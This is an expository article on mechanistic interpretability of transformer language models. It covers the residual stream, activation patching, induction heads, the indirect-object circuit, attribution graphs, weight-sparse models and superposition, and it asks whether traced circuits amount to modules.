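# Functional modularity in transformer language models: circuits, superposition and temporarily active components

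## What happens in a forward pass, and what would count as a separate part?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, a chatbot's software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is finished. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. Every pass uses the same weights, which are numbers fixed by training, but some parts of the network matter a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for another. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what these networks compute, has many names for such parts. Whether any of them counts as a "module" depends on how the word is defined and on what experiments can establish.

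### One prompt, from tokens to logits

This example uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and treats each of its five words as one token. The model is decoder-only, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

The pass begins with a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model copies out the rows for the five tokens. That gives five vectors, one per position, and every layer then adds to them. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

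$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its feed-forward part. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector back, so whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

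Attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own matrices for turning a residual vector into a query, a key and a value. To compute a head's output at "in", the model takes the dot product of the query at that position with the key at each of the five positions, scales the results, and applies a softmax, which turns the five scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the five value vectors, multiplied by an output matrix. If "Tower" gets a weight of 0.9, the head mostly copies to "in" whatever its value matrix extracts at "Tower". The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream independently, which is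 a large part of why it makes sense to study a single head.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. A neuron whose activation is near zero adds almost nothing at that position, though its weights are still there. One feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These neurons all write to the same stream, which is one reason to expect superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions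 by letting their directions overlap.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Suppose the software picks "Paris". No position uses information from later ones, so appending "Paris" changes nothing at the first five positions, and their keys and values remain valid. Standard software stores these keys and values, so the next pass computes only the new position and compares its queries with the stored keys. The store grows with the text and is specific to it. Training and fine-tuning change the weights, but ordinary inference does not, so the only differences inside the model between one prompt and another are in the activations, the numbers computed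 during the pass.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples. Researchers usually identify a feature with a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists work that applies the word to single neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits, and attributes this inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats how to decompose a network correctly as a central unsolved problem. Any claim that a model has separate parts therefore depends on a choice of units that nobody has yet shown to be right.

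Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the logits. Since every component adds to the residual stream, each node has an edge to every later node. A circuit for a task is the smallest subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task, generally no more than 5% of the whole graph.

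One of their tasks is verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet" the model should prefer "are"; after the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". To test a circuit, they run the model on the clean sentence but feed every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted one. If the circuit holds everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are". Their measure of faithfulness is

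$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the whole model's score on the clean input, $m_\emptyset$ its score on the corrupted input and $m_C$ the circuit's score. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Below 1 it lacks edges that help, and above 1 it lacks edges that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues settle for 85%, because the last few points bring in a long tail of edges that each do very little. "Smallest" is more of an aspiration than a finding in most such work: Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test whether a set of components suffices and make no claim that a smaller set would not.

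A circuit is defined for one task. The definition allows the same attention head to be part of the circuits for other tasks, so a circuit is not necessarily a module.

### Removing a part, and swapping it

The oldest way to learn what a component does is ablation, which means removing its contribution and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is crude because real activations are seldom zero. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of the component's information, or it may be that later layers received an input unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a dataset, which is milder but can still produce an unrealistic activation. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resample ablation avoids this problem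 by substituting the component's activation from another real input.

Resampling is a form of activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another. The second prompt determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts that track the language. The experiment doesn't detect parts that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

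The standard illustration, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use and which *PatchLens* (2026) repeats for a lay audience, pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With made-up numbers, it goes like this:

1. On the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", the difference is 3.0, so "Paris" is about twenty times as probable as "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations.
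2. On the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", the difference is −1.0, and "Rome" is ahead.
3. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one head's output with the saved one. The difference is now 2.0.

The effect of the patch, as a share of the full gap between the two prompts, is

$$\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 75\%.$$

The head restores 75% of the effect, but that does not make it responsible for 75% of the computation. Another component could score 60% on the same scale, because one may feed the other, and a component late in the network carries the clean results of everything upstream. The measure can also mislead. A patch that damaged the model until "Paris" and "Rome" had equal logits would bring the difference to 0 and score 25%, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits too. They still prefer the logit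 difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Normalised logit differences remain the usual choice in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), although Zhang and Nanda found that changing the metric or the kind of corruption could change which heads stood out.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same circuit. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that fires on the combination. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour.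 Denoising one component at a time restores the behaviour only for the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted. If two heads could each do a job alone, denoising either would restore the behaviour, but noising only one would not break it.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and a large model may have billions of candidates. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

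$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a M.$$

The first factor is how far the activation moves between the prompts. The second, the gradient, is how steeply the score $M$ changes as the activation begins to move. *AtP* (2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. Suppose the head's output in the example above were a single number that goes from 1 to 4, with a slope of 0.8 at the corrupted end. The estimated effect would be 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with the exact effect of 3.0, so the head would score 60% instead of 75%.

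The gap arises because attribution patching makes a linear estimate of a nonlinear network. In one comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). More recent papers try to correct the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. Attribution patching is a good way to shortlist components, which should then be checked with exact patching.

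### Five tests for a module

A module is a component or group of components that does one job, can be separated from the rest, and affects little else when changed. This definition can be split into five tests, and a part may pass only some of them.

The easiest evidence to gather for a separate part is selective response, meaning that the part is active on inputs that require its function and inactive on the rest. This evidence is only observational. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call selectivity a proxy and contrast it with neuroscientists' standard, double dissociation. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse.

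Showing that a component is necessary requires an intervention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary for verb agreement if mean ablation reduces the model's preference for the right verb to nearly zero. But removing almost any component does some harm, so the effect has to be compared with a baseline. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) subtracts the harm done by switching off a random set of neurons.

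A part is sufficient if it can still produce the behaviour when everything else has lost the relevant information. The faithfulness score measures this for a whole circuit. A single head can hardly pass so strict a test, because its inputs come from earlier layers, so for single components researchers usually measure how much of the behaviour a patch restores.

A part can be necessary for arithmetic simply because it is necessary for everything, so changing a module must also leave other abilities intact. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, made this a numerical test. They studied Command A+, a model whose layers contain 128 "expert" subnetworks and send each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. They switched off groups of 16 experts and called a group modular if removing it damaged its own ability more than removing random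 groups of the same size did, and if the worst damage to any other ability was at most a third as large. Removing the Arabic group raised the model's prediction error on Arabic by 1.80 nats (a logarithmic unit), compared with 0.64 for random groups. The worst damage elsewhere was 0.43, on English, so the group passed easily. Removing the Spanish group raised the error by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic, which was within the one-third limit by only 0.002, and the group failed once they allowed for sampling error. The one-third limit is a convention, and a borderline case like Spanish is a good reason to treat modularity as a matter of degree.

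Finally, a module does the same job wherever the model uses it. A head that copied names in one kind of prompt and closed brackets in another would fail this test, even if it were vital to both tasks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) add the converse requirement of reuse, that the network should use the same part each time the same job comes up. They trained small networks to compute two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, and then removed the weights that the first sum needed. In a recurrent network, accuracy on the first sum fell to 2% while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights, and neither set worked as a general-purpose adder.

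All five tests require someone to pick out the part first, so their results can depend on the choice of units. Saha and colleagues argue that a module may be a subspace, a set of directions spread across many neurons. In one kind of recurrent network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, their index of double dissociation between two of the tasks was 0.00 when they ablated sets of neurons and 0.47 when they ablated subspaces found by a linear transformation. Those networks are far simpler than a language model, but the result shows that failing to find modules among sets of neurons does not rule out a modular computation.

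### What "temporary" can mean

Talk of temporary or short-lived parts runs together three different things, and they need different evidence.

An input-dependent component is a part that is always present in the weights but affects the output only on some inputs or tokens. For example, an expert that handles Arabic is still there when the model processes English, but it doesn't affect the output. To show that a component is input-dependent, an experimenter has to ablate it on different inputs and compare the effects.

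Another is prompt-built state, the activations computed from the current prompt that affect how the model processes later tokens. The stored keys and values for "Eiffel Tower" did not exist before the model processed those words, and they disappear when the software clears the store. This state is new each time, but the fixed weights produce it and determine what effects it can have.

In the most demanding sense, a separate part is a bounded sub-process, meaning a stretch of computation inside the forward pass with identifiable inputs and outputs, its own function, and a beginning and an end. Looking up the city for a landmark and then passing the result on might be an example. To support that claim, a researcher would have to show where the lookup starts and ends, as well as that some heads matter for it. The end is harder to locate because a component's contribution stays in the residual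 stream after the component has run, and any later layer may still read it.

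## What have researchers found when they traced circuits?

One of the first circuits researchers traced in transformers completes repeated patterns. If "A B" has already appeared in a text, the circuit makes "B" more likely after the next "A". It needs only two attention heads, so researchers can follow every step.

### Induction heads

Take the text "Ada Quill opened the door. Ada" and count each word and the full stop as one token. A model that has never met this name can still predict "Quill" next:

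1. At "Quill", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position just before. It writes a vector to the residual stream at "Quill" that encodes "the token before this one is 'Ada'".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer turns the current token into a query that matches keys containing that information. Suppose the match scores 6 at "Quill" and 0 at the other six positions. The softmax then gives "Quill" 98.5% of the head's attention.
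3. The value and output matrices of this later head copy "Quill" to the current position, which raises the logit of "Quill".

The later head is the induction head. Its key at "Quill" must contain information from another position, so an earlier attention layer has to act first. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in models with one.

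The rule works for any "A" and "B", even random tokens, so researchers detect the heads by showing the model a random sequence of tokens twice. They measure how strongly each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of 1,000 common tokens and averages these attention weights over the second copy, so a perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

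*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, including "fuzzy" ones that match similar as well as identical tokens, are responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the prompt alone. The researchers measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Across 34 models, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which most of this ability appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. They also had evidence from ablations in small models, but described their evidence for large models as correlational.

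Later research has supported the proposed mechanism for induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement it. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters for a minimal in-context learning task and a modified transformer. Only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

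Later evidence gives less support to the larger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The term usually means few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives some worked examples of a task and then a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both few-shot learning and the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, and in seven models not at all. But function-vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores, and vice versa, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads had probably removed some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but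 kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did after removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but keeping induction heads reduced accuracy much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed with size.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in two newer kinds of model, one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens.

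Induction heads can be indispensable on tasks close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on synthetic token sequences, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. But a few heads are seldom the whole mechanism, even for plain repetition. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of text the second time it appears. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% (in GPT-2 large) and 63.7% of that gain, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a connected "community" of heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, but the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Feed-forward layers also contribute to copying. In the smallest model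 in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the feed-forward block in the induction head's layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for ablating the head itself.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

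Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along its direct routes to a chosen set of later components. They used it to find the heads that directly changed the logits, then the heads that fed those, and so on back towards the input. This gave them 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Where it acts | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
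| Previous-token heads | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | the same signal, obtained by matching |
| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name-mover heads away from "John" |
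| Name-mover heads | the final "to" | mostly "Mary" | the name, which raises its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | the final "to" | the names | the opposite, which lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name-mover heads | the final "to" | varies | the name, when the regular name-mover heads are missing |

The signal that passes from the second "John" to the end of the sentence mostly encodes a position, so it works something like a pointer to the place the name-mover heads should avoid. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

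Wang and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour their circuit explains by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output. In the whole model, the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. With the other heads replaced, the model kept 87% of that difference. They took the averages over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so the replaced heads still carried information that was constant across the templates, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains which name the model predicts, but not why it predicts a name at all. It also relies on feed-forward layers, which they left running and did not explain. When they ablated all the feed-forward layers after the first, the model could not do the task.

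They also ran a harder test, called completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is still missing something that helps with the task.

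If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the explanation says, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

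Later work cast doubt on the 87% figure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small changes in method: ablating connections instead of whole heads, substituting activations from another sentence instead of averages, and ablating at every token position instead of selected ones. Depending on these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Even with one fixed method, scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

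Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the true circuit in advance. The program outputs the proportion of the characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which the program needs. Swapping in an activation from another input leaves that information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because which circuit performs the task depends on what the ablation removes.

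The circuit is also specific to its model. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names. GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the task, with 79.7% accuracy in the run reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### Attribution graphs

Heads are coarse units, since one head can play unrelated roles in different texts. Neurons are smaller, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a way to build circuits out of features instead.

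Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers of the model they want to study. Its units are features, and a penalty in training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the imitation is

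$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The imitation is too inaccurate to replace the model. In an 18-layer test model, the version with imitated layers chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. So for each prompt the researchers build a closer copy. They run the original model, save its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and hold these fixed in the copy. At every layer and position they also add an error term, equal to the difference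 between the true feed-forward output and the imitation. The error terms guarantee that the copy reproduces the model's output on this prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature affects later ones linearly, and the strength of a connection is easy to compute:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

If a source feature has activation 4 and its weight to a target feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the target. An attribution graph contains these connections among the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and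 group similar ones.

Because the attention patterns are fixed to simplify the graph, it shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads attended where they did. For example, the 18-layer model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the graph leaves out.

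Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. For a prompt that draws an analogy between capitals and countries, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly activating each other. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain. That makes the graph easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model does go back and forth between these features to reach the answer.

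### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it might use a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

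The graph contained two routes, one more direct than the other. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and a group of features that promote naming a capital together activated features that promote "Austin".

This graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "say a capital" features largely alone. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely alone. The model named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

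The researchers then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. The same swap worked with some places that are not US states, but it needed stronger activations, which suggests that those features fit less naturally into this computation.

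The swap is more convincing than some of the other tests because Lindsey and colleagues' method of intervening holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first on the second. When they made the same change in the model and in the copy, the results agreed fairly well one layer later but differed more with each further layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

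Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and a stricter reader might put the share lower. The published cases, which also include mental arithmetic and rhyming verse, come from the successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

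Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the approach. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses an earlier open tool, circuit-tracer, and limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from neurons, without training a transcoder, and automatically describes groups of neurons. It applies this method to a set of questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 32B, both far larger than GPT-2 small. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that also take images as input, though human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. Both this paper and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freeze attention patterns, as Anthropic did, so their graphs also don't explain how those patterns form.

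### Training a model to have simpler circuits

All of these methods look for structure in a finished model. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits found this way may partly reflect the researchers' choice of units. They instead trained models in which most weights are exactly zero.

Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which discourages training from spreading one concept across many neurons. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. About one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

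Researchers trained sparse and dense language models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance when every other node was fixed at its average activation. In a sparse and a dense model that predicted text about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. These circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing their nodes severely damaged performance.

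One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, the earliest feed-forward layer produces two signals. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark. This account covers the complete path down to individual weights, which the accounts of the indirect-object circuit and the Dallas graph do not.

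A second circuit, which closes nested lists in code, led to a surprising prediction. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the context, and in a long list the average shrinks. The model should then treat the list as unnested and close too few brackets. It made this mistake even with the rest of the network intact, and so did dense models of similar ability. A prediction that also holds in dense models is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers could not have produced that result by tuning the circuit to the original task.

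Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect models of this kind ever to reach the frontier. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger improves this trade-off.

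They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to a 4-layer dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task. These results are preliminary and come from very small models, but they bear on whether the tidy circuits in sparse models can help explain ordinary models.

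### Why a circuit need not be a module

A traced circuit accounts for one behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, under a chosen kind of ablation. It can account for that behaviour very well without passing the tests for a module.

The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit serve different functions in different tasks. On repeated text, they copy the token that came next the first time. In the indirect-object task, later heads use the induction heads' output mainly to locate the first "John". Someone who studied only one of these tasks would describe the induction heads' function wrongly, or at least incompletely.

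It is doubtful that even the cleanest example, the quotation-mark circuit, can be separated from the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the sparse model, of which the circuit uses nine. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes across all the training data, some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not. Their harder circuits contained nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, but that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

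The usual checks on a circuit also don't test whether the model's other abilities survive its removal. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit could do the task, whether it left anything out, and whether it contained anything unnecessary. These tests would not show whether removing those heads also ruins the model's ability to, for example, close a bracket or continue a list.

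## What does superposition do to the idea of separate parts?

A module has to be separable from the rest of the network. This is easy to picture if every feature has its own neuron, but harder if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, because some features must then overlap. Nobody can check this directly in a large language model, since nobody has a list of its true features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on features they had chosen themselves.

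### Three features in two dimensions

Their simplest model takes a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, compresses it into a vector $h$ with only $m$ entries, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a constant for each feature that training can adjust. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

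$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ determines how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of $W_i$ and $W_j$. If it is zero, the two features don't affect each other. Otherwise, activity in feature $j$ changes the value the model recovers for feature $i$, which is called interference.

Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two equal to −0.5. With directions of length 1 and $b = 0$,

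$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is active, $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and the multiplication gives $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$. The ReLU removes the negative entries, and the model recovers $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly. If the first two features are active, the multiplication gives $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$ and the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which has the right features at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is $(0, 0, 0)$.

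The value of the overlap depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and all three are equally important. The model could give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, for an average error of $p$. It could also give one feature its own dimension and store the other two in opposite directions along the second. This works unless those two are both active and cancel, so the average error is $2p^2$. The average error of the triangle is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

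| Probability that a feature is active | Ignore one feature | Store two as opposites | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 |

Ignoring a feature causes error every time it occurs, while overlap causes error only when features occur together. Rare features occur together much less often than each occurs, so sparsity favours overlap. In this example, the best arrangement also changes abruptly at $p = 1/2$ and $p = 1/3$. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp changes in trained networks between leaving a feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

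The ReLU is essential. Without it, the triangle would return $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$ even when only one feature is active. For rare features, the average error would be about $1.5p$, which is worse than ignoring one of them. A purely linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

The arrangement also depends on which features often occur together. The toy models tended to store features that always appeared together in the training data at right angles, while features that never appeared together were more likely to interfere. If language models do the same, they best separate the features they use at the same time.

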